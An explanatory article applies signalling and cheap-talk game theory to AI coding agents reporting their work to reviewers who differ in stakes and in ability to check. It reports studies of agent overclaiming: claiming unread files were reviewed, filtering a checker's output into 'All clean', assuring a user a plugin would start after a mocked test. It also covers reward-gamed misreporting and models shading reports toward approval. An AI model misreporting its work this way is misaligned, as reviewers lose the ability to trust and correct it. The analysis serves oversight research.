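# Honest reporting by AI systems to reviewers with different stakes and different ability to check

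## What is the reporting problem when one AI system answers to several reviewers?

An AI system that carries out a long task usually ends by writing a report on what it did, and the people who must approve the work often read little else. Coding agents are a clear example. These are AI systems that edit files, run commands and test software with little supervision. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work.

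The reporting problem is the question of when a reviewer has good grounds to rely on an AI system's report. Economists know the general problem well, since a seller knows more about the goods than the buyer, and a referee knows more about the candidate than the employer. Game theorists have modelled it since the early 1980s. The AI version is awkward because one system often reports to several people at once, who differ in how much a mistake would harm them and how well they can find one.

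### One report, two reviewers

Suppose an AI coding agent changes a company's software and reports that the work is sound. An engineer and a manager read the report. The engineer is responsible for outages, so she loses a lot if she approves defective work. The manager cannot read code and loses much less if the change turns out to be bad. Each separately decides whether to approve the change or hold it back, and the outcome for each depends only on their own decision and whether the work is sound. Both know from earlier jobs that the agent's work is sound with probability 0.7.

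Write G for what a reviewer gains by approving sound work and L for what the reviewer loses by approving defective work, and let holding bring 0. A reviewer who thinks the work sound with probability p can expect, on average,

$$pG-(1-p)L$$

from approving. This comes to zero or more exactly when

$$p \ge \frac{L}{L+G}$$

The fraction on the right is the acceptance threshold, the lowest probability of soundness at which the reviewer approves.

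| Reviewer | G | L | Acceptance threshold | Average result of approving at 0.7 | Decision without a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | −2.0 | Hold |
| Manager | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Approve |

So the two reviewers agree about the odds but decide differently. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) use the same kind of set-up, with one informed party and two listeners who each have two options. They call a case like this "incoherent", meaning that the shared starting probability falls between the listeners' two thresholds. They add that nobody is irrational, since the listeners care differently about the errors they might make.

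The engineer already holds jobs, so a report changes her decision only if it raises her confidence that a job is sound from 0.7 to at least 0.9. The manager already approves them, so a report changes his decision only if it lowers his confidence below 0.5. An agent that reports "sound" on every job is useless to both of them, because the engineer keeps turning away sound work and the manager keeps letting defective work through. Knowing the truth would be worth 0.7 per job to the engineer, who now earns nothing and would then approve the 70% of jobs that are sound. It would be worth 0.3 per job to the manager, whose earnings would rise from 0.4 to 0.7.

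### What a report does to a belief

In the theory's terms, the agent is the sender, and the engineer and the manager are reviewers (economists write "receivers"). The state is the fact that the agent knows and the reviewers don't, which here is whether the work is sound. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, a better-informed sender sends a signal, which may be noisy, to a receiver, who then takes an action that determines how both of them fare.

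Bayes' rule gives the belief that a rational reviewer holds after reading the report. Suppose the agent always reports "sound" when the work is sound, and also does so for a share q of its defective work. Then

$$P(\text{work is sound} \mid \text{report is "sound"}) = \frac{0.7}{0.7+0.3q}$$

Suppose that 70 out of 100 jobs are sound and 30 are defective, and that q is the share of defective jobs the agent reports as sound. If q is 1, the agent reports all 100 as sound, and the reader's belief that any one of them is sound stays at 0.7. If q is 0.5, the agent reports 85 jobs as sound, of which 70 are, so the belief rises to 0.82, which is still too low for the engineer. If q is 0.2, the belief is 70/76, or 0.92, and she approves. Her break-even point is 7/27, about 0.26, so she can act on the report only if the agent reports no more than about a quarter of its defective jobs as sound. The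 manager approves any job reported as sound, whatever q is. He needs the agent to report defective jobs as defective.

A reviewer has to infer q from the sender's past behaviour or from what the sender stands to gain, because the wording of a report doesn't reveal it. Reasoning about gains uses the idea of an equilibrium, which is a pattern of reporting and responding in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour and the reviewers' beliefs match what the sender actually does. Suppose the agent gains from every approval, deserved or not, and the engineer approves every "sound" report because she believes q is 0.2. This is not an equilibrium, because the agent does better by always reporting "sound", which makes the engineer's belief wrong.

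How far a sender can shade the truth also depends on what it can claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory into two families. In one, information is verifiable, so a sender can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. The other, which follows Crawford and Sobel, covers cheap talk, which Farrell and Gibbons define as claims that are not verifiable, not binding and not directly costly to make. In the running example, the sentence "the work is sound" is cheap talk for the manager but at least partly verifiable for the engineer, who could open the files.

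### Truth, information and error

A report is truthful if its literal content matches what the sender knows, and informative if it changes what a rational reviewer believes. A report can have either property without the other. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie by the accepted meaning of the words alone. A message is a lie if that meaning excludes the actual state, true if it includes the state, and the whole truth if it names the state exactly. "The change is either sound or defective" is true but doesn't change any reviewer's beliefs. An agent that wrote "sound" on all its defective jobs and "defective" on all its sound ones would lie every time, but a reviewer who knew the habit would learn the actual state of every job. Inflated letters of recommendation are a mild everyday example, since experienced employers allow for the inflation.

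In Sobel's account, a message deceives when it leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. The agent therefore cannot deceive an engineer who ignores its reports, however false they are, but it can deceive a manager who takes "sound" at face value.

Sobel's definition of a lie also depends on what the speaker believes, which is hard to establish for an AI system. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by comparing an agent's claims with the record of its work. It defines overclaiming as asserting, in the final response, an action or level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. It gives the example of an agent claiming to have read a file it never opened. The test does not require judging intent, and an agent can fail it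 even when the delivered work is correct. In the paper's file-review tasks, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

Honest mistakes can meet that definition too. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added four to-do files to a directory of six and reported a total of fourteen, although the directory listing showed ten. That counts as an overclaim, but it was quite possibly just bad arithmetic. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to the line confirming that the checker had run, then announced "All clean". The line did not establish that the code was free of errors, and a later check found one. Yang and colleagues count a claim as an overclaim if the record contradicts it or if it goes further than the record supports, though they note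 that a claim of the second kind may still be true. They found at least one overclaim in 37.24% of the 435 work reports they sampled.

An error can also occur without overclaiming. For example, every relevant test passes, the agent reports exactly that, and the software then fails in a way that nobody thought to test. The running example simplifies by supposing that the agent knows the state. A real agent has only a record of its own actions and their results, so a truthful report can't settle whether the work is sound when the record doesn't.

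### What "stakes" and "ability to check" can mean

People use "stakes" for at least three quantities. The most obvious is the size of the loss, but the acceptance threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G. If both of the manager's numbers were ten times larger, his threshold would stay at 0.5, but the value to him of knowing the truth would grow tenfold, and so would the amount he should be willing to spend on finding out.

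The manager's L of 1 counts only his own loss. Suppose a good approval gains the company 1 and a bad one makes it lose 9. If an approval has a 0.7 chance of being good, he gains 0.4 on average by approving, while the company loses 2. Approving is therefore rational given his own payoffs but bad for the company.

The third quantity is what the sender gains from each reviewer's approval. Farrell and Gibbons give the sender a payoff with a separate part for each listener, and neither part has to depend on that listener's own gains and losses. The engineer's 9 therefore doesn't determine whether the agent gains more from her approval than from the manager's. The set-up gives the sender no extra reason to be honest with the reviewer who has the most to lose, unless whoever trains or deploys the system ties the agent's payoff to that reviewer's loss. Bias is the gap between the decision the sender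 wants and the one a fully informed reviewer would want, and the same agent can have a different bias toward each reviewer.

Reviewers' ability to check varies just as much, partly because of cost. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) ties a user's cost of verification to competence in the field and familiarity with AI systems. One strategy it describes is to let low-stakes output through and audit harder where an error would be harmful. In the running example, even a perfect check is worth buying only below a price of 0.7 for the engineer and 0.3 for the manager. Reading the code himself would cost the manager more than 0.3, though he could hire someone to do it.

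The ability to check also depends on how accurate the check is, and a check changes a reviewer's confidence by the same arithmetic as a report. If a check passes all sound work and catches 80% of defective work, a pass raises her probability that the work is sound from 0.7 to 0.92. If it catches only half of defective work, a pass raises it to 0.82, and the engineer still holds off. Real checks can establish much less than they appear to. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, a rebuilt plugin passed a startup test in 19 milliseconds, but the test used a mock version of the program the plugin had to connect to. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

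The timing of a check also matters, because a check made before the decision can stop a bad approval. A later one can only help with repairing the damage, assigning blame, and deciding how far to trust the next report. The manager cannot inspect the code beforehand, but he may learn a good deal a week later from whether customers can use the new feature.

In the running example, the person who can check the work also faces the higher losses. This is common in software firms but not guaranteed. A shop owner whose income depends on an online checkout has the same threshold as the engineer, but can read code no better than the manager.

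### What it means to give an AI system a payoff

All of this reasoning assigns the sender a payoff. For a language model, the payoff summarises the behaviour that training rewarded, without implying that the system wants anything. Training makes outputs that score well more likely. If the scoring gave credit to jobs that looked finished, whether or not they were, the trained system will tend to act as if approval were worth something to it in both cases. Biologists apply the same models to begging nestlings and leaping gazelles, with natural selection taking the place of the deliberate choice assumed in economics. Hila similarly treats an AI system's departure from its user's aims more as a disposition produced by its data and training than as an intention.

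Smyth and colleagues suggest how training might produce such a disposition, though they say that testing the idea was beyond their study. On an easy task, the system does the work and reports it done. Harder tasks take more effort to do, but claiming to have done them remains easy. If graders cannot tell the difference, false claims earn reward, which is a form of specification gaming. They also consider a route in which no grader is fooled. If the training tasks were so easy that the system always did what it reported, training never separated doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference shows only later, on harder work. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. On that account, training never rewarded a false claim, so "the behaviour that training rewarded" is a less accurate description, and the payoff is an extrapolation from cases in which truth and success coincided.

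This framework would be unnecessary if misreports were mostly errors or habits. A model might miscount some files, or it might have picked up the convention of ending reports with "Done". The to-do count and the "All clean" message both look like this, but the explanations can be tested because each implies a different pattern. Plain errors should understate the work about as often as they overstate it. A habit of cheerful reporting should overstate it equally for every reader. If a system acts as if it benefits from approval, its reports should lean toward overstatement and also shift when the reviewer, the stakes or the chance of a check changes.

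The direction of misreporting is weak evidence of its cause. Of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 69.3% overstated the success of the task, which seems to fit poorly with random error. But they drew those claims from cases in which a user had challenged the agent, and users have little reason to challenge an agent that undersells its work. Comparing a system's reports to different reviewers would provide better evidence, and would also help reviewers decide how to treat those reports. If misreporting is a fixed habit, reviewers can measure q and put it into Bayes' rule, and it will stay the same until someone retrains the model. If the system responds to its audience, q depends on who reads the report and what they can check, so a value measured with the engineer may be wrong for the manager.

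## When can a reviewer believe a report that cannot be checked?

The manager in the running example cannot read code, so he has to decide based on the agent's report alone. Whether he should believe it depends on what the agent gains from his decision.

### An agent that always wants approval

Suppose the agent gains from approval whether or not the work is sound. If the manager approved after "sound" and held after "defective", the agent would write "sound" on its defective work too, and the manager would learn nothing from the word. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the general argument. A sender that prefers one decision whatever the state will always send the report that makes that decision most likely. In equilibrium, then, every report the agent uses must lead to the same chance of approval. Reports could still move the manager's confidence a little, say to 0.6 on some jobs and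 0.8 on others, but he would approve in both cases. Neither he nor the engineer, if she had only the report to go on, would do better than with no report.

Shared interests make informative reporting possible but don't guarantee it. Sobel points out that a cheap-talk game always has an equilibrium that economists call babbling, in which reports carry no information and reviewers ignore them, even when the two sides want the same thing. A reviewer who expects uninformative reports does best to ignore them, and a sender whose reports are ignored loses nothing by making them uninformative. An agent that wanted approval only for sound work could still end up filling in the same template for a manager who never opens it.

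The result about approval-seeking agents depends on the reviewer making a single yes-or-no decision. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either sale, so it can credibly name the better good, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An agent can do the same with the engineer by delivering two patches and naming the better one. Suppose each patch is sound with probability 0.7, independently of the other, and the agent chooses at random if they are equally good. The named patch is defective only if both are, which has probability 0.09, so her confidence in it is 0.91, just over her threshold of 0.9. Approving it earns her 0.10 on average. She holds the other patch, in which her confidence is only 0.49. The agent gets one approval whichever patch it names, so it has no reason to name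 the worse one.

That honesty is fragile because it depends on the sender being indifferent. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, since a sender with even a slight preference might follow it and ignore the facts. But a sender known to favour one option can keep some credibility if its recommendation of that option is less convincing. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, imagine a think tank that gains 2 if a lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1, and nothing otherwise. One reform is good, each is equally likely to be the good one, and the lawmaker will pass a reform only if he is at least 3/4 sure it is good. The think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good, and also a third of the time when it isn't. A recommendation of reform 2 then leaves the lawmaker exactly 3/4 sure, and he passes it half the time. Both recommendations are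 worth 1 to the think tank on average, so it has no reason to change how it chooses between them.

### A milder conflict of interest

Crawford and Sobel model a sender that wants better work to get a better reception, as the reviewer does, but always wants a bit more than the reviewer would give. To fit the running example to their model, suppose that the manager chooses the share *a* of customers who will receive the change. Let *t* be the quality of the change. The agent knows it, and to the manager every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. He does best by matching the share to the quality, while the agent would like him to go further by an amount *b*, the bias. With squared losses,

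$$\text{manager's loss}=(a-t)^2,\qquad \text{agent's loss}=(a-t-b)^2$$

With a bias of 0.12 and a quality of 0.50, the manager wants to release the change to 50% of customers and the agent wants 62%.

If the scale is fine enough, any positive bias gives the agent a reason to exaggerate. If the manager took numbers at face value, the agent would write 0.62 and get what it wanted. If he learned to subtract 0.12, the agent would write 0.74 instead, and the exaggeration would continue until the agent reached the top of the scale. Wolitzky works through a coarser case, in which quality can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, an agent with quality 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the manager's choice then misses the agent's ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. With a bias of 1/8 or less, the agent gains nothing by exaggerating, because claiming the next step up would overshoot its ideal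 by at least as much as the truth falls short of it.

On a continuous scale the agent can always distort its number slightly, so only vague reports can be believed. In equilibrium the manager responds with one of a few shares, and the agent sends whichever report brings the share closest to *t* + *b*. Agents with similar quality pick the same share, so each report means that quality lies in a certain interval. These shares must be at least 2*b* apart. If two were closer, only agents with quality below the lower share would choose it, and the manager would want to reduce it.

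The ends of the intervals follow from an indifference condition. At the boundary *t<sub>j</sub>* between two intervals, the agent's ideal share has to be exactly halfway between the two shares on offer:

$$t_j+b=\frac{a_j+a_{j+1}}{2}$$

A manager who knows only the interval picks its midpoint. Putting the midpoints into the condition gives

$$t_{j+1}-t_j=(t_j-t_{j-1})+4b$$

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. Reports are fairly precise about poor work and vague about good work, because the agent is always tempted to claim more.

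The lengths must add up to 1, so with *N* intervals the shortest has length

$$\ell_1=\frac{1-2bN(N-1)}{N}$$

This is positive only if *N*(*N* − 1) is less than 1/(2*b*), which makes the largest possible number of intervals

$$N_{\max}=\left\lceil-\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{1+\frac2b}\,\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Crawford and Sobel proved the existence of interval equilibria for a much wider class of losses. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in that proof and repaired it, and the theorem stands.

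With a bias of 0.12, *N*(*N* − 1) must be below 4.17, so there can be at most two intervals: 0 to 0.26 and 0.26 to 1. The agent can therefore say only "below 0.26" or "above 0.26", and the manager responds with 0.13 or 0.63. An agent with quality exactly 0.26 wants a response of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both. At quality 0.25 it wants 0.37 and prefers the low response, and at 0.30 it wants 0.42 and prefers the high one. The manager can believe either report because no agent would gain by sending the other one.

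When the bias is 1/4 or more, reports cannot separate quality into even two intervals, and only babbling is possible. The worst possible work, with quality 0, is the clearest example. With a bias of 1/4, the agent wants a share of 0.25 for this work. A manager who knew the truth would choose 0, and one who knew nothing would choose 0.5, so the agent is indifferent between revealing its quality and being grouped with everyone else. With any larger bias it prefers to be grouped, so no agent sends a low report.

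### What the vagueness costs

The manager's expected loss depends only on the bias and the number of intervals:

$$\frac{1}{12N^2}+\frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}$$

With one interval, the manager's expected loss is 1/12, or 0.0833, which is the loss from babbling. With two intervals and a bias of 0.12, it is 0.0352. The agent's expected loss is always the manager's plus *b*², so vagueness hurts the agent too. The agent's loss is 0.0496 in this two-interval equilibrium, but would be only 0.0144 if the manager knew the exact quality. The agent would be better off if it could commit to telling the truth before learning the quality, but once it knows the quality, it is tempted to exaggerate.

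| Bias | Most intervals possible | Manager's loss with that many | Manager's loss if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |

The last column gives the manager a reason to let the agent decide. If the agent chose the share, it would choose *t* + *b*, and the manager would lose *b*² every time. Wouter Dessein proved in 2002 that, in this version of the model, the manager does better by handing over the decision than by listening to cheap talk whenever cheap talk can be informative. This is because he loses more from the agent's vagueness than he would from its bias. The result assumes that the bias is known and steady. A manager who let an agent with an unknown bias decide could do much worse.

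These figures also assume the most informative equilibrium, although babbling is an equilibrium at every bias. Wolitzky sets out one argument for expecting the informative one, which is that an agent with the worst possible work should not wish it could prove how bad the work is. With a bias of 0.12, such an agent wants a share of 0.12. Under babbling it gets 0.5, so it would rather prove its work is the worst and get 0. With two intervals it gets 0.13, which it prefers to 0. In the uniform case, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes this test. The argument makes that equilibrium more plausible, but a real manager could still ignore the reports he receives.

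### When false reports cost the agent something

Cheap-talk models assume that a false report costs the sender nothing. If training penalised false statements, an AI system's payoff should include a cost for making them, as well as any gain from a favourable decision. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds such a cost to the Crawford–Sobel model. Kartik was writing about people, and his examples include penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying accounts, and a dislike of lying. In his worked example, an agent that claims quality *m* when the quality is *t* incurs a cost of *k*(*m* − *t*)². For an AI system, a large *k* stands for strong honesty training. Because the exaggeration is squared, one big lie costs more than several small ones of the same total size.

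In the equilibrium Kartik studies, agents with lower-quality work each make a different claim, and nearly all of them claim too much. The inflation is

$$m-t=\frac{b}{k}\left(1-e^{-km/b}\right)$$

The inflation starts at zero for the worst work and climbs toward *b*/*k*. With a bias *b* of 0.12 and *k* equal to 1, an agent whose work has quality 0.38 claims about 0.50. The manager knows the pattern and reads 0.50 as 0.38, so the inflation doesn't fool him. It doesn't help the agent, but the agent can't stop, because the manager would read an honest 0.38 as something lower.

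The pattern fails near the top of the scale, where the agent cannot exaggerate any further. In this example, the agent claims 1 for every quality above about 0.83, so the manager cannot tell excellent work from good work. Even so, his expected loss is about 0.0004, compared with 0.0352 under cheap talk and 0.0144 if he let the agent decide. With a penalty for lying, some information gets through whenever the bias is below *k* + 1/4, including cases where cheap talk alone would convey none. Kartik shows that reports approach the truth as *k* grows. As *k* shrinks toward zero, the agent claims the top of the scale for almost everything, and any remaining information must come from the cheap talk that accompanies the claim.

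How well this describes trained honesty depends on what training penalises. Kartik's penalty applies to literal falsehood, and an AI system could learn to avoid false statements but choose convenient true ones, such as "quality is at least 0.4" for work at exactly 0.4. He extends his model to allow true but vague statements without penalty, for a sender that always wants to look as good as possible. The same equilibrium holds if the reviewer reads every vague claim as the lowest value it allows. The manager should therefore treat "at least 0.4" as 0.4, and "most tests pass" as just over half.

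### Language models in the sender's role

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had language models play the sender in this game. Each prompt gave the model the state to six decimal places, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one short message to the receiver. The original plan, fixed before data collection, covered four models, five biases from 0 to 0.12, three prompt wordings and 200 states for each combination. The latest version adds two prompts and four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, for a total of 39,569 calls. The receiver was a statistical decoder that estimated the state from the message.

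The researchers measured how far a message narrowed down which of 20 equal bands the state was in, on a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full revelation). They left Llama-3.3-70B out of the averages because 16.4% of its messages broke the required format.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
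| 0.08 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. They mostly sent a bare number equal to the state plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. If the offset were constant, a calibrated decoder could recover the state exactly, so the decline to 0.815 suggests that the models followed the rule less exactly at larger biases. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the equilibrium predicts.

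The models behaved almost the same whether the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff or told them that accurate and honest communication was important. The 99.5% figure pools the wordings, so the models added the bias even when the prompt asked for honesty. It is harder to say whether they were lying, because a bare "0.62" could be a false claim that the state is 0.62 or an open suggestion that the receiver should choose 0.62, and the prompt didn't specify which. A sender that expected the receiver to copy its number would choose the same offset on either reading.

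In a further prompt, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the models the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64%, and the four older models almost never did. The researchers conclude that the reasoning models can play the strategy but tend not to. They qualify "can" because the formula is standard and probably in the training data. When they gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode the instruction with any regularity, stating an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 almost never did, so it may have been fitting its answer to whatever number it received.

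A simpler reason not to read the result as evidence of honesty is that vagueness would not have lowered the model's loss. The decoder learned each sender's habits and corrected for them, so a model that revealed everything lost only *b*², and one that switched to intervals lost more. Adopting the hint raised the model's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues make the same point and propose testing models in settings where vagueness does lower the sender's loss. Training inside the game might also change the behaviour. Their paper cites simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which senders that learned by reinforcement tended to reveal less as the bias rose.

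An error in the decoder nearly led to the opposite conclusion about the reasoning models. The original decoder took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line from that number to the state. This worked for bare numbers, but with the hint, the same model might write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another, and the decoder put 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact boundaries of the seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, yet the decoder scored it at 0.170 and the analysis found only two intervals. A separate mistake prevented the interval-counting method from ever finding more than two.

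After the researchers fixed the counting method and gave the decoder a separate rule for each type of message, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.540, close to the equilibrium value of 0.529, with six intervals detected. They also searched the raw text for correct intervals without the decoder, and the percentages for the hint prompt come from that search. The near-full revelation in the table doesn't depend on this fix, because the messages there were mostly bare numbers. Still, a report can contain nearly everything and look like noise to a reviewer who reads it the wrong way.

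### Reading a report with a known or unknown bias

The decoder could undo the offset because the researchers fitted it to messages paired with the true states, separately for each model, wording and bias. The manager has no such record for work he cannot assess, and nobody tells him the bias. Suppose he thinks the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.12. A report of 0.50 then means a quality of 0.50 or 0.38, and his best choice is 0.44, which is off by 0.06 either way, for a loss of 0.0036. Away from the ends of the scale, his expected loss from this kind of report equals the variance of his belief about the bias, so even a large bias does him no harm if he knows its size.

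Even if the reviewer took every number at face value, with a bias of 0.12, he would lose only about 0.0144. That is the same as if he had let the agent decide, and less than the 0.0352 he would lose in the best equilibrium with the theory's strategic sender. These advantages last only while the offset stays the same. If he started subtracting 0.12 and later training rewarded the model for larger releases, the offset could grow, and his correction would be out of date without his knowing it.

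Correcting for a known bias also requires a numerical report. If the agent in this example wrote "sound" whenever its inflated estimate exceeded 0.50 and "defective" otherwise, a manager who knew the bias would learn from "sound" only that the true quality was above 0.38. He would learn more by asking for the estimate itself.

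## What changes when one report goes to several reviewers?

In the running example, the engineer and the manager read the same report. A report that every reviewer sees is public, and a message to only one reviewer is private. With private messages, the agent can tell the manager that the work is sound and the engineer that it is defective. A public report rules that out, so the agent has to weigh what it gains from one reader against what it gains from the other. Suppose for now that the engineer doesn't open the code, so the report is cheap talk for both.

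### Adding up the agent's gains

Farrell and Gibbons built the simplest model of this situation. The work is either sound or defective, and the engineer and the manager each approve it or hold it. The agent's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on the engineer's decision and a part that depends on the manager's. We can set each part to 0 when that reviewer decides wrongly. Then *v<sub>s</sub>* is what the agent gains when the engineer approves sound work instead of holding it, and *v<sub>d</sub>* is what it gains when she holds defective work instead of approving it. For the manager, the same gains are *w<sub>s</sub>* and *w<sub>d</sub>*. Any of the four can be negative. An agent that wants the engineer's approval whether or not the work is sound has a positive *v<sub>s</sub>* and a negative *v<sub>d</sub>*.

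Suppose the engineer believes a private report. If the work is sound, the truth earns the agent *v<sub>s</sub>* and a lie earns it 0. If the work is defective, the truth earns *v<sub>d</sub>* and a lie again earns 0. The agent therefore has no reason to lie to her when

$$v_s\ge 0\quad\text{and}\quad v_d\ge 0$$

and the same holds for the manager with *w* in place of *v*. A public report moves both decisions at once, so the gains add up state by state:

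$$v_s+w_s\ge 0\quad\text{and}\quad v_d+w_d\ge 0$$

A babbling equilibrium always exists, and an honest one also exists when these conditions hold. Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases. Each pair below gives the gain for sound work and then the gain for defective work.

| Gains from engineer | Gains from manager | Sum | Honest in private with | Honest in public | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
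| (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | Both | Yes | Full communication |
| (3, 3) | (−1, −1) | (2, 2) | Engineer | Yes | One-sided discipline |
| (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | (2, 2) | Neither | Yes | Mutual discipline |
| (1, 1) | (−3, −3) | (−2, −2) | Engineer | No | Subversion |
| (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (6, −2) | Neither | No | No communication |

Suppose the agent's gains are (3, 3) with the engineer and (−1, −1) with the manager. The agent would like to mislead the manager, but a public lie would also mislead the engineer, so the agent would lose 3 to gain 1. The manager can believe the report because the engineer receives it too. If the gains are instead (1, 1) and (−3, −3), a public lie would gain the agent 3 and lose it 1, so the engineer cannot trust a report shared with the manager, although she could have trusted one made to her in private.

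Negative gains in both states mean that the agent benefits whenever the manager is wrong, which is an odd incentive for a coding agent. The same pattern occurs if the agent only wants the manager's approval. Gains of (3, 3) from the engineer and (1, −1) from the manager add up to (4, 2), so the public report is honest. With gains of (1, 1) and (3, −3), the sum is (4, −2), and the agent reports defective work as sound.

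Mutual discipline requires that the agent be tempted to mislead the two reviewers in opposite directions. Suppose the agent wants the engineer to approve, but a hold from the manager brings it more computing time. If the work is defective, calling it sound in a report to both would gain the agent 1 through the engineer and lose it 3 through the manager. If the work is sound, calling it defective would gain 1 through the manager and lose 3 through the engineer. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands. It would exaggerate its profits to the rating agency and understate them to the union, so neither can believe what it says in private, but both may be able to believe a public statement.

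But opposite temptations are not enough. If the engineer's approval were worth *a* and the manager's hold were worth *b* in both states, the sums would be *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*, which can't both be zero or more unless *a* equals *b*. The agent has to care more about the engineer's decision when the work is sound and more about the manager's when it is defective.

If the agent would be honest with each reviewer in private, all four gains are at least zero, so both sums are too, and it would also be honest in public. But an agent that is honest in public may not be honest with each reviewer in private, because a positive gain with one reviewer can outweigh a negative gain with the other in the sum. Adding readers whose approval the agent wants doesn't make it more honest, because each one adds another negative number to the sum for defective work. An extra reader helps only if the agent gains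 by reporting defects to them.

### Whose stakes count

These conditions don't depend on the reviewers' own losses. In the subversion case, the engineer has more to lose than the manager, but the manager determines the report's value because the agent's gains from the manager are three times its gains from the engineer. If the agent's gains from the engineer rose from 1 to 4, the sums would be 1 and the public report could be honest.

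A company could also have the agent report privately to the engineer. In the subversion case, the agent has no reason to lie to the engineer alone, so she would learn the state, and the manager would be no worse off than with a public report that neither of them could believe. Farrell and Gibbons mention letters of recommendation, which may be less honest if the writer knows the candidate will read them, and treaty negotiations, where playing to the public can prevent substantive discussion. The engineer's report would have to stay private, because if she habitually forwarded it to the manager, the agent would have the same incentives as with a public report.

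The reviewers' own stakes do affect whether the agent wants to say anything informative. In the running example, without a report the engineer holds and the manager approves. If the mutual-discipline gains are reversed, to (−1, 3) from the engineer and (3, −1) from the manager, the agent wants her to hold and him to approve. An honest public report is still possible and earns the agent 2 in either state, but saying nothing earns it 3 in either state. If it says nothing and the work is sound, it gets 3 from the manager's approval and 0 from the engineer's mistaken hold. If the work is defective, it gets 3 from her hold and 0 from his mistaken approval.

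Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss in the same position, with two candidates for one promotion. Each candidate will stay if she thinks she has a fair chance and leave if she learns that the other will be promoted. The boss wants both to stay, so he gives no hint of who will get the job. Forcing him to make a statement would not help, since he could say the same thing whoever was going to get it.

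If both reviewers would hold without a report, the agent has less to gain from silence. With the same gains, it would earn 0 on sound work by saying nothing and 2 by telling the truth, while defective work would earn it 2 either way. Farrell and Gibbons argue that silence is then unlikely to last. An agent with sound work could point out that it gains from being believed only if the work is sound, and the reviewers would have no good reason to dismiss this argument. The argument works whenever both reviewers would make the same decision without a report and an honest equilibrium exists. An agent that prefers silence in both states has no reason to make it.

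### Reports that reveal only part of the truth

If the sender doesn't randomise, a report about two possible states reveals either everything or nothing. Farrell and Gibbons point out that with three states, a public report might separate one state and lump the other two together, so discipline and subversion become matters of degree. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, studied this by adding a second reviewer to the Crawford–Sobel model. In that model, quality can take any value from 0 to 1, and a biased sender can credibly report only which interval the quality falls in.

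Suppose the engineer and the manager each decide how much to raise or cut a separate budget. The agent would like both changes to equal the quality *t*. The engineer prefers *t* + *b*<sub>1</sub> and the manager *t* + *b*<sub>2</sub>, so a positive bias here means that the reviewer wants more than the agent does. If a public report leads both to expect a quality of *r*, the agent's loss is

$$(r+b_1-t)^2+(r+b_2-t)^2=2\left(r-t+\frac{b_1+b_2}{2}\right)^2+\frac{(b_1-b_2)^2}{2}$$

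The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the agent reports as if it faced one reviewer with the average of the two biases.

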